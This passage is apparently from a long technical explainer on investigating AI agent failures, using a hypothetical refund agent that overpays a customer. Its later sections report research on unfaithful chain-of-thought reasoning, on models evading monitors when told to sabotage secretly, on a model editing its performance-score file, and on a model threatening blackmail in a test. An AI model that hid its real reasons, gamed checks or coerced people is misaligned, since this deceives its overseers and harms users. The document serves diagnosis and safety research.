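A common definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns a failed run into a successful one. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they hold the earliest responsible. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected:

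responsible step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

Step 4 seems to fit, because a summary that mentioned the kettle would probably have led to a $40 refund. Step 5 may also fit, since the model could have asked which item was damaged, but step 4 came first.

The definition covers only mistakes, so somebody has to decide beforehand which steps were mistaken. Without that restriction, step 1, where the model looked up the order, might count as the responsible step. Looking up the order wasn't wrong, but asking the customer for a photo instead might have prevented the overpayment.

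The definition can fail when a run contains two faults. Suppose the payment tool also has a bug that makes it refund the whole order, whatever amount the model requests. Either fault alone is enough to cause the overpayment. Correcting only the summary or only the tool wouldn't prevent it, so by this definition the run has no responsible step.

Alternatively, suppose the tool works, but a second agent is supposed to compare large refunds with the customer's ticket and approves this one without opening the ticket. Correcting either agent's mistake would prevent the overpayment, so under the definition, the summariser is responsible only because it acted first.

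| What the engineer corrects | Each fault is enough | Both faults are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Overpayment | Overpayment |
| Only the summary | Overpayment | Correct refund |
| Only the other fault | Overpayment | Correct refund |
| Both | Correct refund | Correct refund |

The formal version in Zhang and colleagues' paper avoids the first problem by also adjusting the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would repair the payment tool too, and the summariser would be responsible again. But it would also count harmless slips as responsible. If the model misspelled the customer's name at step 1, correcting the spelling and everything after it would prevent the overpayment. A useful experiment corrects one step and lets the agent carry out the rest without further corrections.

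Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It averages how much each fault adds to the chance of failure, alone and in combination with the others. Shah tested the method on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost none, and the total matched the known answer of 0.91.

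However, Shapley values would split the blame equally in both columns of the table, and an engineer needs to know which column applies. The shop has to make two repairs in the first case but only one in the second. The results for each combination are therefore more useful than the shares. Since n suspected faults have 2ⁿ combinations, two faults have four but ten have 1,024, so investigators need a short list of suspected faults.

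### Replay and re-execution

During a replay, the harness runs again but gets every model reply and tool result from the record. By default, *NovaFabric* ends a replay with an error if the harness makes a call with no recorded answer or leaves a recorded answer unused. A replay that finishes without an error is good evidence that the harness took the same path and that the record contains the answers it needed. An engineer can also replay a run through repaired code and find the first point where the new path differs from the old. But replay can't show what the model would have done with a different context, because no model runs.

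To find that out, the engineer has to re-execute the model call. The simplest way is to rerun only that step, sending the same context to the model many times and counting how often it makes each request, without carrying any out. This estimates the probability of each choice at that step, but it doesn't show whether a later step would have caught the mistake.

The engineer can instead re-run the agent from that step to the end. This measures the effect on the final outcome, as the definition requires, but the result is harder to interpret. If the engineer re-runs from the order lookup at step 2, the summariser also runs again and may keep the word "kettle" this time. If it does, the lookup will seem to have mattered when it didn't. Shah's solution is to find the latest step from which re-running still changes the outcome, since re-running from any later step still ends in failure.

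Shah therefore looks for the last step that matters, while Zhang and colleagues look for the first, so they can pick different steps. If the model at step 5 asked the customer for details half the time, the responsible step under Shah's rule would be step 5, because a second try there often prevents the overpayment. Under the definition from Zhang and colleagues, it would still be step 4.

Running a step again can also miss a fault that occurs every time. If the summariser always drops the name of the damaged item, running it again changes nothing, and Shah's rule won't identify the summariser as the cause. To detect the fault, the engineer has to replace the summariser's output with a correct summary. Shah's software supports this kind of change, and can force an action, replace a tool result, edit the context or swap the model. Shah validated the attribution methods only on simulated runs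 with known answers, and the demonstrations used mock tools.

### Keeping the tools from acting again

Rerunning step 6 with the live payment tool could send the customer another $1,280. The safest approach is to stop the replay as soon as the model requests a tool and judge the request itself, which is enough to test step 5.

If the run has to continue, the harness can answer tool calls from the record, provided the recorder kept full results and not just hashes. But after a successful correction, the agent's calls differ from the recorded ones. If the model now requests a $40 refund, the recorded confirmation of $1,280 is the wrong response. The shop then needs a test copy of the payments service, with the customer's account restored to its state before the refund.

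When NovaFabric can't use the record to answer a call, it classifies the call by what it might change and runs it only if the operator has permitted that class. It treats every such MCP call as having unknown effects. It reports network connections made during a replay but doesn't block them, so the engineer should work on a machine that has no live credentials and can't reach the real payments service.

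A restored copy may also differ from the original in ways a hash doesn't reveal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed procedure instead of a model. The restored copies matched one another for all 24 states. But they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

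The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all the copies of a state continued from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed the mismatches with the original run. An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the error, so at least one comparison has to be with the original run. The mismatches didn't change the final score in any of the 24 cases, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such mismatches would affect a real model.

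### Why the same input can give different outputs

At each point in its reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most hosted models don't give the same reply to the same context every time, even at temperature zero, where they should because the software always picks the most probable token.

This starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum:

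(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. Everything the model writes after that is based on different text.

The order of addition changes because a supplier processes several customers' requests in one batch. The software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give varying replies. A popular earlier explanation was that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

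To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company replaced the numerical routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

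The replacement routines are slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the routines, and later versions may be faster. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-editing models, reports an overhead of about 34%. That is a vendor's headline figure, so a team should time its own model before relying on it.

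Deterministic serving doesn't help if the supplier has withdrawn main-0903, the release that answered at step 5, or has changed the model behind that name. Either way, the engineer can only test a different model. Running the model on the shop's own machine avoids both problems. Shah found that a local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

Even perfect determinism would not remove the need for repeated trials. Twenty identical replies to the same context count as one observation, and a trivial change of wording might produce a different reply. Determinism lets an investigator reproduce a run exactly without recorded outputs, but only if the original run was also deterministic.

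### Testing the summary in the refund run

If the agent overpays half the time, half the re-executions will succeed even though nobody has fixed anything, so one success proves very little. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance failure. The engineer therefore needs to run step 5 many times, with and without the suspected fault.

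First, the engineer sends main-0903 the exact recorded context 20 times, with the original settings. Then the engineer restores the dropped information, so that the summary's first line says "kettle arrived damaged" instead of "item arrived damaged", and sends the new version 20 times. Nobody carries out the model's requests. Suppose these are the results:

| Context for step 5 | Requests for $1,280 | Rate | 95% interval |
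|---|---|---|---|
| As sent | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| With the line restored | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p in n trials, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The two intervals are far apart. The difference between the rates is 90 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 96, so chance is a very poor explanation.

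The experiment shows that the wording of the summary made the difference at step 5, and the trace shows that step 4 produced that wording. Together they are strong evidence that the summarising step caused the overpayment in this run.

The engineer still doesn't know how often the summariser makes this mistake. That requires re-executing step 4 on its original input. If the summariser drops the item's name with probability q, the expected rate of full refunds is

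0.95q + 0.05(1 − q)

The rate is 14% at q = 0.1 and 95% at q = 1. A 14% rate might reflect an occasional slip, while a 95% rate would affect nearly every customer with a similar complaint and a long enough ticket.

The engineer should also read the other 19 replies to the restored context. If they request $40, the correction fixed the failure. If they refuse the refund, the shop avoids overpaying but still owes the customer money. The engineer could test in the same way whether an instruction to ask which item was damaged would also have prevented the error.

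The two sets of calls should alternate, so that an unannounced model update affects both. The restored words should go in the same place as before. If the engineer restored the word "kettle" in a new message from the customer, any effect might come from the new message and not from the word. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which changing the source label on a false claim, but not its wording, changed the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. One such change was from the model's own thought to a tool result.

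Restoring the whole ticket would make the context longer as well as more informative, and length alone can affect the result. To check for this, the engineer could run a third set of calls with irrelevant text of the same length added instead, which should leave the refund rate near 95%. The engineer could also try the reverse, replacing the item's name with "item" in a similar run that went well and checking whether overpayments appear.

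Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a larger experiment of this kind by Min and colleagues. It covers 590 points where a harness shortened the context of an agent working in a simulated set of apps. From each point, the agent continued three to five times with the new summary and three to five times with a less shortened context. It is hard to judge any single summary from so few runs, since even five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of 57%. But the researchers can estimate the average effect across all 590 points. They rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded steps but didn't measure whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

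Restoring text also leaves everything else unchanged, including any damage the agent has already done. That isn't a problem between steps 4 and 5, because nothing else happened there. But if the agent had already emailed the customer to promise $1,280, restoring the word afterwards would understate the effect of the bad summary. Inherited damage can be considerable. In ChainSWE, a coding benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier repairs.

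### Automated failure attribution

Testing one suspected step took 40 model calls. At that rate, testing every step of a 200-step run would take 8,000 calls, even without running the agent to the end each time. Researchers have therefore tried giving the transcript to a language model and asking it to name the responsible step.

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the systems came from an algorithm that assembles a team of agents for each question, and one was a carefully built general-purpose system. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each run, which took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled those cases by discussion.

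The models searched the transcript in one of three ways: reading it all at once, reading one step at a time until they identified a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. In 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the responsible step. On the carefully built system, the best step score was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

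Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the responsible step because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an answer with the wrong step can still have the right agent. Knowing only the agent may be little help to an engineer if that agent acted 30 times.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models can find the errors in a trace and give the type and location of each. Its benchmark contains 148 traces in a format based on OpenTelemetry, in which four annotators marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Neither the annotators nor the models had to decide which error caused a failure, so even a perfect answer would list an average of more than five possible causes per trace.

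Those scores come from an earlier generation of models, and researchers have since built methods specifically for the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 labelled failures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which models how an error spreads from one step to the next. In the paper's comparison, EMFA has the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, ahead of the previous leader, CHIEF, and stays relatively accurate on long logs. But every method in that comparison is still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

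Even a perfect score on Who&When would only show agreement with three experts who had read the logs. They applied a definition about what would happen after a correction, but they didn't make the corrections and run the systems again. Two newer benchmarks deal with this in different ways:

- Who&When Pro, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, replays the start of a run exactly and then plants one error. Its 12,326 labels are therefore known from the start. But with a single planted error, it can't test the cases where two faults interact.
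- *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the change that a diagnosis proposes, runs the agent again and checks the outcome with a program instead of an AI judge. A diagnosis scores if the change works, even if the change comes later than the earliest cause.

The second approach suits an engineer who mainly wants a repair that works, but a successful repair isn't enough for an investigator who has to say where the failure began. In the refund run, an approval gate before step 6 might have stopped the payment even though the fault began at step 4.

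The transcripts can also omit the responsible step. *A Mechanistic Study* defines a transcript as a list of agents' outputs, one for each step, so a harness edit such as step 4 wouldn't be on it. Investigators should therefore give the attribution model the complete trace, ask for several suspects, and test each one. Testing five suspects at 40 calls each would take 200 calls, compared with 8,000 for the whole run.

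### Feature attribution and trace-based diagnosis

Feature attribution, an older way to explain an AI system's output, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a single prediction. SHAP, a widely used version, is based on Shapley values. For a program that sorts job adverts, SHAP might show that the word "software" pushed an advert into the IT category.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared this approach with diagnosis from traces. They had GPT-5 read the traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. For each run, it judged whether the agent had violated any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the task's current state. They did not give GPT-5 the outcomes of the runs.

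In the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the violation most strongly associated with failure. GPT-5 found it in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. The study's percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, although its summary of the results gives 22 and 28. Only two of the web-research runs succeeded, which is too few to show how successful runs differed from failed ones.

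To apply SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict success in the airline tasks from GPT-5's six yes-or-no labels. SHAP ranked acting in line with the user's goal as the label with the most influence on the prediction, followed by keeping track of the state. The researchers conclude that the trace-based method can find where a particular run went wrong, whereas SHAP can only summarise patterns across many runs.

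The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. GPT-5 had the whole trace, while SHAP had only six labels per run and no information about individual steps, so it could not have found the responsible one. The study also had no planted faults or expert labels to check whether GPT-5 had found the right step. A better test would use runs with known, planted errors and give both methods the same steps to choose from.

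Both methods also report associations. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though in their abstract they use causal terms, writing that losing track of the state "reduces success probability by 49%". The association may arise because difficult tasks make agents both lose track and fail. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to correct the agent's understanding of the task partway through a run and re-execute the rest.

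Another result from Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how such a pattern can mislead. In a safety benchmark for AI agents, they found that 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the pattern could simply reflect the benchmark's design rather than a greater danger from service responses.

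## Judging the agent's own stated reasons

Testing a suspected cause by re-execution takes dozens of model calls, but the agent has often already given a reason, which takes no extra calls to read. At step 5 of the refund run, just before requesting $1,280, the model wrote "Policy gives a full refund for damaged goods." This correctly described a real policy. But in the re-execution example, restoring one dropped word to the summary cut full-refund requests from 95% to 5%, even though the policy was in the context both times. An investigator who accepted the stated reason would have missed the fault in the summariser.

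Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes the factors that determined the output. A reason can be true, relevant and sensible without being faithful.

### Before, during and after the action

What a stated reason can prove depends partly on when the model wrote it.

| When the model writes it | Example from the refund run | What it can be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Chain of thought leading up to the payment request | Facts, plans and assumptions that were in the text when the model chose |
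| With the action | A "reason" field in the payment request | The justification on offer at the time, which others can check against the record |
| Afterwards, on request | An answer to "Why did you refund $1,280?" | Possible causes to test |

A model produces text one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so reasoning that comes before an action can influence it, but may not. Order also matters within a single tool call. If a payment request has the field "amount" before the field "reason", the model writes the amount first, so the text of the reason can't have affected the amount. The recorder should preserve the order of the fields and note whether the supplier returned the full chain of thought or only a summary.

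An explanation requested afterwards comes from a new model call. The harness sends the transcript back with a question, and the model uses it to write a plausible answer. By then, the supplier may have changed the model, and the values computed inside it during the original choice are normally gone. The answer may still give an investigator useful leads. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that asking follow-up questions, and reading the reasoning the model writes in response, made it easier to predict properties of the model's behaviour.

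### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

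In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some words, though, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced, so even an admission was poor evidence that the pairs had affected a student's answer.

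Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out which causes would be plausible instead of observing what went on in their minds. Another of their experiments supports this. People who read an extract from a novel said that a particular passage had increased the extract's emotional impact, and people who read a version without the passage predicted that it would, but the passage had no detectable effect.

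The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs may have been only one of several causes, so a student who mentioned the brand's fame could have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment as evidence against introspection in general are wrong about what introspection is supposed to observe.

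Language models may not work like shoppers, but this suggests a useful way to check an agent's explanation by giving the same transcript to a different model that took no part in the run. If the second model also says that the agent followed the refund policy, the agent could have given that explanation without special access to its own computation.

### The hint method

Researchers can test models much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that favours one answer, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor:

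share mentioned = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all answers that changed to match the cue

If 40 answers change and the reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of them, the share is 25%. Some answers change by chance, so the researchers also need to repeat the question without a cue. The method looks for what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes as a shortcut, where the cue affects the answer directly and leaves the written reasoning almost unchanged. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning.

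Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a prompt in which the right answer to every worked example was "(A)". Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the cue.

Those models predate training in long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested two models that had such training. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a reasoning model used a hint in a question but wrote that it saw none.

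### Cues that arrive through tools

In those experiments the cue was in the prompt, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each scenario included a cue to the user's views, with the same wording whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues were plain summaries, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

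The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They combined this with how often the answers matched the preference:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers match and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

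All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate at which models adopted a preference without stating it was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

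Instructions didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of all relevant information, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less informative about cues in user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 points.

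These figures may overstate concealment, because an answer can match the user's preference without the cue having caused it. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match about half the time. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched, with the lowest rate for raw material in tool results. If cues from tools had less influence, more of those matches would be coincidences, and leaving the cue out of the reasoning would be accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. The labels also came from an AI judge, and a second judge from another company found the same overall pattern but credited every model with stating the decision more often.

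The study also tested how much the reasoning helps a monitor, another model that reads transcripts for signs of tailoring. GPT-5.6 Luna, used as the monitor, scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the reasoning to the context and final answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages and made no detectable difference for cues in tool results. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning in both cases.

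### When the written reasoning matters more

The hint method may understate the value of stated reasoning, because a model can use a hint without working anything out. If a task is too hard without intermediate steps, the model has to write some of them down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. By this argument, a complicated plan to break into a server is more likely to appear in the chain of thought than a small bias towards the user's politics. This is one reason to take seriously the motives that investigators inferred from agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case.

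Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If removing the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work showing that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer, so length alone doesn't show how much of the reasoning mattered.

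OpenAI calls behaviour monitorable if a monitor can predict its important properties, such as whether the model is cheating. This is less demanding than faithfulness, since an incomplete chain of thought can still reveal the cheating. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models which think for longer tend to be more monitorable. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

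The refund agent is a weak example for this argument because choosing $1,280 over $40 required adding two prices, which a modern model can do without writing anything down.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

Developers have treated readable reasoning as a safety feature worth preserving. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described preserving monitorability as "a core goal of the research program".

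OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. The score depends on how often the monitor catches the behaviour in question and how often it correctly clears a run without that behaviour. Astra's chain of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and it mostly disappeared when the reasoning was longer.

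It remained in two sets of tests, one covering destructive actions and the other covering health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. In both, the researchers' cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Similarly, the refund agent gave a good argument by citing the policy but left out what made the difference. But in the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the cue more often than Sol's did. An investigator should therefore read the answer as well as the reasoning, since either may contain something the other omits.

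Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters or avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This worries OpenAI because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide things in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to sabotage a task secretly, but it didn't seem able to hide reasoning that it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

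These results don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in ordinary use. In most of the evasion tests, the model was told to evade, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But Astra can do more than earlier models without any written reasoning, so fewer tasks require it to write its reasoning out.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the looped architecture that Astra reportedly uses, which sends data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take this further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control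 over its chain of thought, but says it is still investigating what did.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores often come from another model, called the grader. Suppose a grader reads the refund agent's chain of thought and deducts points whenever it contains "the customer won't notice". The agent could avoid the deduction by treating customers honestly, or by leaving out the phrase and treating them as before. The second may be easier to learn, and it would make the record look better without changing the behaviour.

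For this reason OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during training, according to an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. OpenAI also disclosed there that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought, which affected released models. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that monitorability had declined. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that direct grading of this kind wasn't significant in Astra's training, so hiding the reasoning from graders evidently isn't enough to keep a model monitorable.

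### Reading a model's activations

If the text doesn't reveal why the model chose as it did, the next step is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model's output depends on these activations whether or not what they represent appears in the written reasoning.

The difficulty is interpreting them. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations hℓ would change those of the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

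Jℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hℓ

They then use this average to translate the activations at any point in a run into scores for words:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ hℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning final activations into words, and softmax converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply.

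Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives evidence that these readings can identify causes. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through, and Claude answers 8. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. This test uses the same logic as restoring a line to the refund agent's context, but the change is made inside the model.

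The lens has also picked up misconduct. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found material it could use to blackmail an executive. It didn't do so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

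The readings are incomplete because the basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it could hardly do any multi-step reasoning. An influence on a simple choice might therefore never appear in the lens. In one experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language Claude said a passage was in, but not the language it used to continue the passage.

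Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company has released code and a demonstration on open-weight models, so others can test the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is an attempt to reproduce a small example on one of these models. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on similar readings to detect unfaithful reasoning, and report that it works across several datasets and model designs. A classifier trained on artificial hints would still need separate testing before anyone relied on it to investigate a real agent.

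### Adding activations to the flight recorder

Nobody seems to have built these methods into a recorder for working agents. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an essay described in its own text as "only a research idea", proposes four levels of detail. The lowest level keeps identifiers and the results of automatic checks, the next two keep summaries of the activations, and the highest keeps the full activations. A flagged event, such as an attempt to reach sensitive data, would switch the recorder to full capture for a set number of steps.

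Full capture takes a lot of space. For a model with L layers, each producing w numbers of b bytes for every token, a context of n tokens needs

n × L × w × b bytes

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number would produce 0.96 megabytes of activations per token. Storing them for the 1,900-token context of step 5 would take about 1.8 gigabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the text. An agent making 10,000 such calls a day would produce about 18 terabytes of activations daily.

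Recording only after a flag saves space but may start too late. Nothing in the refund run looked suspicious at the time. A rule that flagged every payment request would start recording after step 5, by which time the model had already chosen the amount. To capture that choice, the recorder would need to hold the last few calls in temporary memory, as a cockpit voice recorder holds recent audio, and save them when a flag appeared.

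Recomputing the activations later would avoid both problems. The essay points out that anyone with the same model and text can run the text through the model again. The text includes the recorded output, so the model doesn't have to choose any words and rounding differences can't change the output, though they can still change the activations slightly. The essay suggests storing only a hash of the input, but the recorder has to keep the exact context and output.

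Someone also has to keep the version of the model that the agent used. If the model is hosted, only the supplier can do this and run the analysis. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives to reading the chain of thought. A shop could ask for a contract that lets an investigator request such an analysis within a fixed period, but the supplier might refuse because of cost or secrecy. Activations can also reveal the same personal data as the text they came from.

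### Testing the refund agent's reason

To learn more about the policy's role, the engineer can remove the policy from the summary and run step 5 another 20 times, which requires no access to the model's internals. If the model then requests no refund in 18 of the 20 calls, that would be good evidence that the policy helps explain why the agent gave a refund at all. The missing word "kettle" would still explain why the refund was $1,280 instead of $40.

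The stated reason would then be a faithful answer to one question but a misleading answer to the other. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about their own subjects, who may have named a real cause but missed the one the experimenter had varied. The model need not have hidden anything, since "kettle" was never in its context.

The model could still have reported the gap that the missing word left. If its chain of thought includes "The summary doesn't say which item was damaged, so I'll assume both", investigators have direct evidence that the assumption was in the text before the model chose the amount. If the ambiguity doesn't appear in the chain of thought, they can't tell whether the model overlooked it or resolved it without writing anything down. The Jacobian lens might help if a word such as "unclear" or "both" scored highly just before the payment request, but the absence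 of such words would prove little.

The shop could also make the payment tool require more than a free-text reason. For a damage refund, the tool could ask for each damaged item's number and the customer's words that identify it, and the harness could look for those words in the original ticket. The refund agent would have had no customer's words to enter for the laptop. If it had invented a quotation, the quotation would have failed the check before any money moved, whatever the model's real reason for including the laptop.

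## Writing an explanation that the record supports

The refund agent's stated reason was true but left out what made the difference. An investigator's report can have the same fault. Here are two accounts of the run with the damaged kettle:

> A customer reported damaged goods. The agent looked up the order and the shop's policy, which gives a full refund for damaged goods. The policy doesn't specify whether a full refund covers only the damaged item or the whole order. The agent refunded the whole order, $1,280.

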